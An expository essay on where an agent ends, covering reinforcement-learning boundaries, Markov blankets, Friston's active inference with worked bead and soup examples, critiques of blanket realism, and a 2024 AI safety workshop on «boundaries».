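# Where an agent ends: active inference, embedded agency and gap-junction accounts of the boundary between agent and environment

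## What does it mean to ask where an agent ends?

An agent is a system that takes in information, acts, and behaves in a way that an observer can usefully describe as pursuing goals. Its environment is everything outside it. The boundary is whatever separates the two, which may be a physical surface such as a skin, a set of variables in a model, or a choice by whoever describes the system. Biologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers all use these terms. They usually don't need to examine the boundary, because a cat is easy to tell apart from the field it hunts in, but other systems are harder to separate from their environments.

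In a tissue, protein channels called gap junctions join the inside of a cell to the insides of its neighbours. Ions and small molecules pass through these channels without entering the space between the cells, so the cell's membrane looks like a clear boundary but doesn't fully separate the cell from its neighbours. If the tissue closes a wound as a unit, the cell could be an agent, part of one, or both.

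A person with a failing memory might keep addresses in a notebook and consult it as readily as other people consult their memories. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that such a notebook can count as part of the person's mind. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites an older example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person uses a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person's means of acting and observing. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that agency can spread over a social network, which makes the skin an even weaker guide to where an agent ends.

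It can also be unclear where a software agent ends. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one trained program, each working on its own task, and all of them read and write a shared file. There might be a thousand agents here or one. Counting chips does not settle the question, because several copies can share a chip and one copy can run across several chips.

### The standard picture

Most AI research starts from a model in which somebody has already answered the question. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, and the usual reference is Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop that runs in steps. At step t the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, S(t), and picks an action, A(t). One step later the environment returns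 a reward, R(t+1), and a new state, S(t+1), and the loop starts over. A single function describes the whole environment:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability of next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a.

One example in the chapter is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3.

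A state here must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, which is called the Markov property. Battery level has this property in the toy world, because anyone who knows the current level and the action can't predict what happens next any better by also knowing the robot's earlier history. If the robot recorded only which room it was in, the room would not be a full state, because the history would still improve predictions. For example, an hour of searching suggests a low battery.

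If the robot's behaviour is fixed, the loop becomes a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. For example, the robot might always search when its battery is high and always recharge when it is low. Suppose a search leaves a high battery high nine times in ten, and recharging always returns a low battery to high. Over a long run, the robot then spends ten steps in every eleven at high charge, whichever level it began with, and this long-run distribution is called the chain's steady state.

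A designer has to choose the states, actions and rewards before using the loop, and Sutton and Barto say that this choice determines the boundary in practice. The agent and environment can interact only through these signals, so the model cannot represent a robot dropping a can on its own processor. It also cannot represent an agent splitting in two or merging with its neighbour. An agent modelled in this way, outside its world and connected to it only by an input and an output channel, is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

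Textbooks disagree about where to draw the line between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and a person's muscles and skeleton. The reward also belongs to the environment, even when something inside the body computes it, because it defines the task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". Applied strictly, this rule leaves very little inside the agent. People cannot rewrite their own memories at will, so the rule gives no reason to count a person's memory as part of the agent but exclude their notebook. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* instead describes an agent as a body and a controller, where the controller receives percepts and issues commands. It includes the body in the agent even though the controller deals with body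 and environment as a single thing, and the body can act without the controller, as in a human reflex or a robot's stop button.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives a reason to think the choice of boundary is more than bookkeeping. Researchers can formulate the same learning problem differently depending on how they treat pre-processing. If a neural network processes the observations, for instance, they can put all its layers inside the agent or only the last few. Abel and colleagues report Jiang's result that this choice changes important quantities, including the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) and the Bellman error (a standard measure of how inconsistent an agent's value estimates are with one another). Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can also shift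 during learning, as the agent's control and understanding grow.

### Causal graphs, information and Markov blankets

To say anything more exact about boundaries one needs a way to write down what depends on what. The standard tool is the causal graph: a dot (or node) for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. A node's direct causes are its parents and its direct effects are its children. Given such a graph, the probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor per node, each depending only on that node's parents:

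P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

Two variables x and y are conditionally independent given a third, z, if once you know z, learning either x or y tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z). For example, rain and slipperiness are conditionally independent given wetness, because if you already know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change your estimate of how slippery it is. Rain and sprinkler use are conditionally independent given the season. They are correlated over the year because both depend on the season, but they are not correlated within a season.

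Learning about a common effect, by contrast, links causes that were unrelated. Within a season, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. But if you know the pavement is wet and then learn that the sprinkler was off, rain becomes much more likely, because something must have wet the pavement. Pearl points out that learning only about a later consequence, here that the pavement is slippery, also links the two causes.

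Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a room is equally likely to be hot or cold and a thermometer is right nine times in ten, the reading carries about 0.53 bits about the room. A perfect thermometer's reading would carry 1 bit. Two separate coin tosses share 0 bits. But if a bell rings whenever the coins match, anyone who knows whether it rang can work out one coin from the other, so given the bell, the coins share 1 bit. Two variables are conditionally independent when their mutual information, given a third variable, is exactly zero. Any amount above zero is a leak, and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, bases his measures of boundary crossing on this idea.

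Researchers have also applied mutual information directly to agents. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, describes a proposal by David Krakauer and co-workers that asks how well a system and its environment together predict the system's next state. That quantity splits into two parts:

I(S(n), E(n); S(n+1)) = I(S(n); S(n+1)) + I(E(n); S(n+1) | S(n)).

S is the system and E is the environment. The first term on the right is the information that the system's present state provides about its own future, and the second is the information that the environment adds. The first term is large when the system's present state largely predicts its future. As Baltieri notes, the proposal includes no clear rule for separating S from E.

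A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes what lies inside it conditionally independent of what lies outside it. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for nodes in a graph, where the arrows show which nodes belong to the blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021) explain that a node's blanket consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. The blanket for rain, for example, contains the season, which affects rain, the wet pavement, which rain causes, and the sprinkler, which also wets the pavement. Slipperiness is outside the blanket because wetness already accounts for it. Rain and the sprinkler have wetness as a common effect, so if the blanket included wetness but not the sprinkler, the sprinkler would still carry information about rain.

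Statisticians value the Markov blanket because it reduces computation. Bruineberg and colleagues draw a network with eighteen hidden variables and pick one that has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Those six variables are its blanket, and a program can estimate the chosen variable from them alone instead of averaging over all seventeen others.

Causal graphs of this kind cannot contain loops, but an agent and its environment affect each other in a loop. The usual remedy is to give every variable a time stamp, so that the state at step 1 affects the action at step 1, which affects the state at step 2, and so on. The Markov property is then a blanket in time, because given the present state and action, the next state is independent of everything that came before.

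The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a theory of living things on a likeness between Markov blankets and an animal's sensors and muscles, which stand between its inside and the world much as a blanket stands between a node and the rest of its graph. But having a blanket isn't enough to make something an agent, because any group of nodes has one. For example, the pair wet and slippery has a blanket consisting of rain and sprinkler, yet nobody considers a pavement an agent.

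### Three questions, often run together

The pavement example shows why "where does the agent end?" is several questions. One is about membership, or which parts belong to the agent, assuming there is one. With Bohr's stick, everyone accepts that the person is an agent, and the question is whether the stick is part of that agent.

Whether a system is an agent at all is a separate question from where it ends. Abel and colleagues adapt a definition under which a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. Finding a boundary is therefore not enough to show that a system is an agent. The other conditions are hard to apply too. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and deciding whether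 that goal is meaningful requires a further principle.

Another question is whether the boundary is in the world or in our description of it. Sutton and Barto raise this in an exercise about driving. The driver's actions could be defined as turning the wheel and pressing the pedals, as torque on the tyres, as muscle twitches, or as choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is a free choice, and the exercise comes without an answer. Baltieri sorts formal definitions of an agent into three groups by what they imply about this question. In the first, agency depends on the observer, and calling a system an agent is justified if that helps to predict it. The second group looks for agency in the system's own causal structure. The third makes it a relation between a system and something else, such as its environment or an observer.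 He doubts that the causal definitions are independent of the observer, since somebody must choose the variables before any causal graph exists.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A cell's Markov blanket bears on membership and does not by itself show that the cell is an agent. People can draw the membership line in several places, but this does not settle the question of status, because agency could still be more than a way of talking. A mountain, for example, has no exact edge and is still there when nobody describes it. The membership question could also have a factual answer for some systems and none for others.

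### Three accounts and a workshop

Three bodies of work address the boundary between agent and environment. Active inference, Friston's account of perception and action, defines the boundary statistically, as a Markov blanket, which consists of the states through which the environment affects the inside and the states through which the inside affects the environment. Embedded agency starts from the premise that an agent is part of the world it acts on, made of the same stuff and smaller than the whole. The Cartesian picture, in which agent and environment interact only through well-defined channels, is therefore at best an approximation. Work on gap junctions, much of it by the biologist Michael Levin, describes cells that join into a larger agent when the channels between them open and leave it when the channels close.

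These literatures have different methods and mostly different readers, but a November 2023 announcement listed them together. In *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, Lakin (2023) invited people who had worked on active inference, embedded agency, gap junctions in biology, formal computer security, or any other way of telling an agent apart from its surroundings. An early wording of the call, credited to Lakin's username, Chipmonk (2023), left computer security out of that list and mentioned secure computer systems only as an example of something with a boundary, alongside bacteria, nations and human minds.

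The organisers had a practical interest in boundaries, because much of an agent's safety might be definable as the preservation of its boundary. Lakin argued that a bacterium survives only if its membrane does, and that a mind keeps its integrity only if it can hold off manipulation. The definition is attractive because nobody would need to know what the agent wants. Respecting a bacterium would mean leaving its membrane intact, which requires no theory of bacterial preferences. Lakin quotes Critch's hope that boundaries will prove more fundamental than preferences as a basis for relations between people and AI. Computer security belongs on the list because engineers there already build and enforce boundaries, for example by giving encryption keys only to the processes that need access to a piece of memory. The biological argument is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that an intact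 boundary is necessary for survival, and a bacterium can still starve with its membrane intact.

The workshop met in Austin, Texas, on 10 to 12 February 2024. Lakin's newsletter post *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* lists thirteen participants, including Critch, Baltieri and two researchers on embedded agency, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. The post points to a written dialogue of the same name, from shortly before the workshop, between Lakin and another participant, David Dalrymple (known as davidad). The dialogue opens with a summary of Dalrymple's aim as Lakin understood it, which was to locate the important boundaries in the world, chiefly those around humans, and then protect them. This would achieve much, though not all, of what "safety" in AI safety means.

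Near the end of the exchange between Chipmonk and davidad, Lakin raised a difficulty about the question of status. He suggested that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. The abstraction would no longer hold if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and the means to simulate it. If he is right, a rule of respecting boundaries would protect people less from a system the more information it has about them.

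## How does active inference separate an agent from its environment?

Active inference places a system's boundary at its Markov blanket, so the boundary is a limit on information, as it is in Lakin's difficulty. The theory rests on the free energy principle, Karl Friston's claim that anything that persists and has a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. Active inference applies this principle to perception and action, which both reduce the mismatch between what a system expects and what it senses.

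Friston treats agents as a special case of a more general argument. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argued that lifelike organisation is almost inevitable wherever many parts interact at short range. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) extended the argument to every "thing" that can be told apart from other things, from particles to people, and introduced agents only near the end.

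### A system that keeps returning to the same states

The construction begins with a list of variables, x, that describes a system together with its surroundings. The variables change partly in a regular way and partly at random, which physicists write as a Langevin equation:

rate of change of x = f(x) + ω.

The flow, f(x), is how the state x would move without the random noise, ω. For a bead on a spring in a warm liquid, x is the bead's displacement from rest, f(x) is the pull of the spring, and ω is the effect of the liquid's molecules hitting the bead.

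Friston then assumes that the whole system settles into a steady state, as the can-collecting robot did. In 2013 he called such systems ergodic. In 2019 he described a nonequilibrium steady state, which lasts only while energy flows through the system. An animal gets this energy by eating. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) makes having a steady state part of the definition of a system. The paper claims only that organisms hold relatively steady for relatively long periods, a sensible limit because they also grow, age and die.

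The long-run distribution gives every state a probability p(x), and the surprise of a state is −ln p(x). Rare states have high surprise, whether or not anybody is there to feel it. At steady state the flow must take the form

f(x) = (Q − Γ) × slope of the surprise at x.

Γ is the strength of the noise. The part of the flow with Γ carries the system towards less surprising states, which it occupies often, and exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The part with Q carries the system around a contour of equal surprise. Friston compares the combined flow to a winding mountain path.

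The bead's long-run distribution is a bell curve, so in suitable units its surprise is x²/2 plus a constant, and the slope of that surprise is x. The downhill flow is then −x, which is the pull of the spring. At this stage "minimising surprise" is another way to describe a system that keeps returning to where it usually is, though the phrase sounds more purposeful.

### Sensory and active states

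Friston next divides the variables into four groups, according to which variables can directly influence which others, and illustrates the groups with a cell. Two of the groups, the sensory states and the active states, together make up the blanket.

| Group | In a cell | What its rate of change may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| External states | the surroundings | external, sensory and active states |
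| Sensory states | the surface of the membrane | external, sensory and active states |
| Active states | protein filaments under the membrane | sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal states | the chemistry inside | sensory, active and internal states |

The surroundings therefore cannot act directly on the filaments or the inner chemistry, and the inner chemistry cannot act directly on the membrane surface or the surroundings. Influence still travels in a loop, because the surroundings change the surface, the surface changes the chemistry, the chemistry changes the filaments, and the filaments change the surroundings. In a visual example from *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), the position of an object is an external state, the pattern of light on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state.

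Friston counts the blanket as part of the thing, and calls the blanket and the internal states together a "particle", whatever their size. He would therefore include a robot's sensors and motors in the robot, provided they follow the rules in the table, whereas Sutton and Barto assign them to the environment.

The rules concern influence, but a Markov blanket is a matter of probability. What Friston needs is that, at steady state,

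p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket).

Friston argued in 2013 that parts that interact only through short-range forces cannot directly affect distant parts, so whatever lies between them must form a Markov blanket. But the lack of direct influence does not by itself guarantee that the distant parts are independent given the blanket. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) adds the condition that certain terms in the circulating part of the flow, the part containing Q, must vanish.

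### Three beads on a line

A small example has this independence, although it does not follow the rules in the table, because both the inside and the outside act directly on its one blanket variable. Three beads lie on a line between two walls, in a warm liquid. Identical springs connect the left wall to an external bead, the external bead to a blanket bead, the blanket bead to an internal bead, and the internal bead to the right wall. In units where the springs and the temperature have strength 1, the long-run distribution of the three displacements is Gaussian, with the precision matrix

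| | External | Blanket | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **External** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Blanket** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Internal** | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A precision matrix is the inverse of the table of variances and covariances. A zero in it means that the two corresponding Gaussian variables are conditionally independent given all the others. The zeros here occur because no spring directly connects the two end beads.

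Inverting the matrix gives variances of 0.75 for each end bead and 1 for the blanket bead. Neighbouring beads have a covariance of 0.5, and the end beads have a covariance of 0.25. The end beads therefore correlate at 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so if you see one of them to the right of its resting place, the other is probably to the right too. They share about 0.085 bits of mutual information. Knowing the blanket bead's position removes all of it:

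covariance given the blanket = 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The two end beads also have the same expected displacement, which is b/2 when the middle bead, the blanket, is displaced by b. If the middle bead sits 2 units to the right, each end bead sits on average 1 unit to the right. The external bead's expected position can therefore be inferred from the internal bead's.

Friston interprets this match as inference. He takes the expected internal state to encode a probability distribution over external states, which he calls a belief. Here the belief would be a bell curve centred on the internal bead's expected position, with a variance of 0.5. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would give exactly this distribution to a person who could see the middle bead and had to estimate the position of the hidden one.

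The match follows from the springs, and no bead has learned anything or has anything to gain. The external bead's expected position encodes an equally good belief about the internal bead, so the example gives no reason to call one an agent and the other its environment. The "belief" is also not present in the internal bead at any particular moment, because the bead fluctuates around its expected position with a variance of 0.5. Only an average over many moments with the same b would reveal b/2.

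A blanket can also exist without any inference. If the spring between the blanket bead and the internal bead were cut, the blanket bead would still separate the two ends. But the internal bead's expected position would be zero whatever happened elsewhere, so it could encode nothing. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) lists conditional independence as only one of the conditions for the inferential reading. The system must also have a steady-state distribution, and a smooth function must relate the expected internal state to the expected external state.

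### What free energy adds

In the bead example anyone can calculate the exact distribution of the external bead. In most realistic models this calculation is too large. Statisticians then use an adjustable estimate, q(external), and improve it by lowering a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL[q(external) || p(external | blanket)] − ln p(blanket).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate q is from the correct distribution. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln p(blanket), is the surprise of the blanket's present state. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and it equals surprise when the estimate is exact, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also sets out.

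The formula seems to need the very distribution that was too hard to calculate. Its use comes from a rearrangement:

F = average under q of −ln p(external, blanket) − entropy of q.

Entropy measures how spread out q is. This version needs only a model of how external and blanket states occur together, which is usually much easier to write down. It is called "free energy" because it resembles the physics formula, an energy minus an entropy, but it does not refer to physical energy.

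In Friston's theory the internal states determine q. Perception changes the internal states to bring q closer to the correct distribution, which lowers the KL term. It does not change the surprise, because it does not change the blanket's state. Action lowers the surprise by changing the blanket's state. The active states are part of the blanket, and they also change the sensory states by altering the surroundings. An animal with cold skin might perceive that the cold comes from a draught, which improves its estimate, and then move into the sun, which warms its skin.

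The bead example shows the sizes involved, although its single blanket bead has to serve as both a sensory and an active state. If q is a bell curve centred on m with the correct variance, then

F = (m − b/2)² + b²/2 + 0.92.

Suppose b = 2 and the estimate is still centred on 0. The KL term is 1 and the surprise is 2.92, so F is 3.92. Moving the estimate to its correct centre at 1, which corresponds to perception, lowers F to 2.92, the minimum for b = 2. If something then pushes the middle bead back to b = 1, which corresponds to action, and the estimate follows to 0.5, F falls to 1.42.

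Active inference represents a system's goals through the surprise term. Surprise depends on the system's own long-run distribution, so the states it usually occupies count as the states it expects. In 2019 Friston used this distribution both to explain what the system senses and to specify what it works towards. The theory thus derives something like a preference from how often a state occurs, whether or not that state is good for the system. If an animal spent most of its life hungry, hunger would count as one of the states it was working towards.

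Planning needs another quantity, because the sensory states that an action will bring about have not happened yet. For each course of action, Friston adds risk and ambiguity and calls the sum expected free energy. Risk is the distance between the external states the action would probably lead to and those the system usually inhabits. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the blanket even if the external states were known. A system that lowers ambiguity goes where the evidence is clear, as in Friston's example of a person who looks for lost keys under a lamp post. He derived expected free energy as an upper limit on the surprise of future states. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), however, notes that in a later version of the theory it is not a limit on surprise, so planning is less closely connected to the rest of the theory than perception is.

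Engineers can use these formulas without accepting the free energy principle. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) sets up active inference with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces observations, and does not need the principle. The designer of such a program decides which variables are observations and which are actions, as in the reinforcement-learning loop, so the program's success would not show whether Markov blankets exist in nature.

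### A simulated soup

To show that a blanket can form without a designer, Friston simulated what he called a primordial soup of 128 subsystems, which can be thought of as large molecules moving on a plane. Each had a position, a velocity and three further variables that represented its electrochemical state and varied chaotically. Subsystems less than one unit apart affected each other's electrochemical state. They repelled each other strongly at close range, and a weaker force attracted those with similar electrochemical states. A steady pull towards the centre and a drag on all movement kept the soup together. Friston also made a third of the subsystems, chosen at random, able to respond electrochemically to their neighbours but unable to influence them.

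He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds and then looked for a blanket in four steps:

1. He recorded in a matrix, A, which subsystems had influenced which others at any time in the last 256 seconds.
2. He calculated B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, which links each subsystem to the members of its own blanket.
3. He scored each subsystem by how strongly it belonged to the most interconnected cluster in B (the scores are the entries of B's principal eigenvector) and labelled the eight highest scorers internal.
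4. He read off the blanket of those eight from B. Members of the blanket that external subsystems influenced became sensory, and the others became active.

The eight internal subsystems lay close together, surrounded by the blanket. The active subsystems sat beneath the sensory ones, which reminded Friston of the skeleton that supports a cell's membrane. The silenced subsystems had drifted to the edge, and none ended up inside in any of his simulations.

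The result depends heavily on the set-up. Friston chose the number eight, and a different number would have given a different inside and blanket. Closeness is mutual, so only the silenced subsystems could produce the one-way influences that distinguish active from sensory subsystems. Friston identified the blanket from the record of which subsystems had influenced which, and did not measure whether the inside and outside were independent given the blanket. Pearson has since made that measurement on simulated chemical spots that grow and divide, and found that a spot's inside and outside were not independent given the flow of chemicals across its edge.

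Friston then tested whether the internal subsystems carried information about the external ones. He summarised their electrochemical activity over the last 512 seconds in 32 patterns and used these to predict the movement of each of the 82 external subsystems. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five of the 82 predictions were more accurate than the best reversed one, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials. The best-predicted subsystem was the farthest from the internal ones.

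This is good evidence that the inside and the outside were statistically connected, but weaker evidence of inference, because the end beads in the spring example are statistically connected too. The patterns drew on internal activity up to 16 seconds after the movement as well as before it, so the test was not strictly a forecast, though Friston reports that the relevant activity seemed to begin before the clearest event. He also left open whether the inside was responding to the outside or causing its movements.

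The last experiment tested whether the structure maintained itself. Friston silenced the active, sensory or internal subsystems in separate runs and followed each for 512 seconds. The intact cluster kept its shape, while the damaged ones broke up, most severely when the internal subsystems could no longer affect each other. He took this as a sign of autopoiesis, a living thing's capacity to produce and maintain itself. A plainer explanation is that Friston had made the attractive force depend on similar electrochemical states, and subsystems that cannot influence each other electrochemically tend to lose that similarity. The cluster would then break up whether or not its subsystems were performing inference.

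Friston concluded from this that biological self-organisation is an "inevitable and emergent property" of any ergodic system with a Markov blanket. The simulation supports a weaker claim, that short-range interactions can hold a cluster together and carry information from its surroundings to its middle.

### Cells within organs within organisms

A system can have many Markov blankets. Friston pointed out in 2013 that an animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) bases a general account of living things on this nesting, in which parts with their own blankets form a larger system that also has one.

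To get from one level to the next, Friston's 2019 monograph first sorts the variables into particles, each with internal states and a blanket. It then leaves out the internal states, because other particles interact only with a particle's blanket. From each blanket it keeps the patterns that change slowly and treats the fast ones as noise. The slow patterns obey a Langevin equation of the same form as the original, so they can serve as the variables of a larger system, which can be sorted in turn. In a worked example, Friston grouped 896 variables of the soup into 128 particles, then grouped the slow patterns of those particles into larger particles.

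On this account, a cell in a tissue is both an agent and part of one. It has a blanket at its own scale and, at the next scale up, helps make up the tissue's blanket or interior. No scale is privileged. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* stresses that an organism's blanket need not coincide with its biophysical boundary, so a notebook used by someone with a failing memory could in principle fall inside that person's blanket.

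Because so many things have blankets, it is harder to say which blankets belong to living things. Friston acknowledged in 2013 that there are probably uncountably many blankets in the universe, and suggested that those of living things might be the ones with the lowest entropy, meaning that they vary least. He recognized a problem with this, since a petrified stone varies even less. Living things also have to move among their states while returning to a limited number of them. He offered this as a conjecture, and it gives no threshold at which something with a blanket becomes an agent.

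### Whole paths instead of single moments

In the original construction, the inside is independent of the outside at any given moment, conditional on the blanket's state at that moment. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, note that systems with the right pattern of influences do not generally have this property at steady state.

Two neighbouring houses show why. Call one external, the other internal, and the air between them the blanket. Each house slowly drifts towards the temperature of the air, with some random variation of its own, and neither is big enough to warm the air. The houses do not directly influence each other. Yet if it was warm all afternoon and has just turned cold, both houses are still warm, and we cannot tell this from the present air temperature. If all the rates and noise levels are equal, the correlation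 between the house temperatures is 1/3, the same as for the end beads. Conditioning on the present air temperature lowers it only to 1/5. The flow in this system has a circulating part that links the air to each house, and terms of this kind must be zero in the original construction.

A complete record of the air temperature would bring the correlation to zero. Later versions of the theory therefore define the blanket over paths, where a path is the whole course of a variable through time. Beck and Ramstead explain that a known blanket path acts like a known outside force on two separate systems, whose remaining variation is independent. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also states the blanket condition over paths.

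The division into sensory and active states matters more here than it did before. Both end beads pull on the middle bead, so both affect how it moves. If you know exactly how the middle bead has moved and then learn that one end bead was pulling it to the right, you should shift your estimate of the other end bead to the left. The end beads are independent given the blanket's present position but slightly dependent given its path, which is the reverse of the houses example. Friston's rules prevent this dependence because the inside cannot push directly on a sensory state and the outside cannot push directly on an active one.

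Probabilities of paths are in one respect simpler than probabilities of states. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) notes that once the starting point is known, only random kicks make the path uncertain. The most likely path is the one with no kicks, where the system follows its flow. In this version of the free energy principle, the most likely path of the internal and active states, given a path of sensory states, is a minimum, or at least a level point, of a free energy for paths. *On Bayesian Mechanics* emphasises that this needs no steady state. The theory can therefore cover things that grow or last only briefly, and Beck and Ramstead include flames, which Friston had ruled out in 2013. However, an observer can no longer find the boundary from a snapshot and needs the blanket's history.

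The path version also came with a proposal about which things with blankets behave like agents. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston and Da Costa, 2022) separates inert particles from active ones, and ordinary particles from "strange" ones. A strange particle can be described as inferring its own actions as well as the world outside, so it appears autonomous. A stone and a person may therefore both have blankets, but the person would differ in how the states within the boundary relate to one another.

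## Does a Markov blanket pick out one real boundary?

Suppose five beads sit in a row between two walls, with equal springs joining each bead to its neighbours. The third bead is a Markov blanket because, once you know its position, knowing where the first two beads are doesn't help you predict where the last two are. The second bead is also a blanket, with one bead on one side and three on the other, and so is the fourth. The second and fourth beads together form another blanket, with only the third bead inside. All of these conditional independences are exact, so picking out one blanket as the boundary requires some other criterion.

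We could add a rule, such as picking the bead whose two sides share the most information when its position is unknown. That is the third bead, whose sides share about 0.21 bits, compared with about 0.16 bits for the second or the fourth. If we instead picked the bead whose sides share the least, the second and fourth would tie. Neither rule comes from the definition of a Markov blanket, and neither determines which end of the row is the agent.

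Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with their network of eighteen hidden variables, where labelling a different variable as internal gives a different blanket. As with Friston's soup, the modeller has to choose what counts as internal before identifying the blanket.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues' larger complaint is that much of the free energy literature treats part of a statistical model as a physical edge that an organism must preserve to stay alive. In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a model, as a contour line is part of a map, and statisticians use it to decide which variables to keep in a calculation. Bruineberg and colleagues call this statistical tool a Pearl blanket and the physical edge a Friston blanket.

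Allen and Friston use "Markov blanket" in two senses in a 2018 paper. They write that a Markov blanket can describe the boundary between a system's internal and external states, which treats the blanket as part of a statistical model (a Pearl blanket). A page later they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which treats the blanket as the boundary itself (a Friston blanket). Pearl blankets have a long record of success in statistics, but that record doesn't support Friston blankets, which need a further premise about how the model corresponds to the world.

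Friston needed such a premise for his simulated soup. He built his matrix of influences from the electrochemical effects alone. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he gave no reason for leaving out the forces that moved the subsystems, and that including them might have produced a different blanket. They also don't find it significant that the blanket surrounded the inside like a membrane, since one would expect this in a dense soup where subsystems affect only their near neighbours.

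Their example of a knee-jerk reflex shows that a blanket can fit badly with the ordinary idea of where a person ends. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also command the same neurons. In a simple causal graph, the hammer and the brain's command are both parents of the spinal firing. If we label the brain's command internal, its blanket includes the spinal firing, which is its child, and the hammer, which is the child's other parent. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* classes blanket states as sensory if external states directly cause them. The doctor's intention causes the hammer blow, so the hammer would be one of the patient's sensory states.

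Labeling the spinal firing internal instead doesn't help. The hammer and the brain's command would then both be sensory states. The blanket would also include a passer-by's kick to the leg, because the kick is another possible cause of the leg's movement.

The blanket's position depends partly on how much detail the modeller includes in the graph. A coarse graph can put the hammer in the blanket, but the hammer actually hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. A graph with these steps would leave the hammer outside the blanket. Each further refinement, down to the ions at the last channel in a nerve cell, would move the blanket further inwards.

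Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that researchers are running two programmes under one name. In "inference with a model", somebody uses a model to estimate something hidden, as a neuroscientist does when inferring a mental process from a brain scan. An animal's brain may do something similar with its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to using blankets here, as aids to calculation. In "inference within a model", the model contains both an agent and its environment, and researchers try to show that one part infers the state of the other. Bruineberg and colleagues think that only this second programme could reveal anything about where agents really end, and that it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

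### Must there be only one boundary?

The paper drew thirty-five published commentaries. One accepted that Markov blankets do not supply a single principled boundary, but argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to do so. It added that the extra assumptions needed to pick out a blanket are not arbitrary, and that relying on them does not make the blanket just a useful fiction.

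This seems right but incomplete. A body has more than one real boundary, and which one matters depends on what we want to explain. The skin is the relevant boundary for how a person loses heat. To explain why a body rejects a transplant, we need the immune system's distinction between the body's own cells and foreign ones, which counts a transplanted kidney as foreign even though it is well inside the skin.

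But the reply weakens one attraction of blankets, which was that they seemed to let a system set its own boundary. In a 2019 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Ramstead and co-workers said that they were letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". If choosing the blanket takes an extra assumption, whoever makes that assumption partly determines the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues notice that Ramstead and co-workers later write, in the same paper, of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*.

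According to another commentary, there is only one kind of blanket, and how we may interpret it depends on the model it comes from. If a model's variables have positions in space and affect only their near neighbours, a blanket may well be a physical surface. In a model of household spending, it would not be. This is a more precise version of the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets, and the modeller still has to show that the model supports the interpretation.

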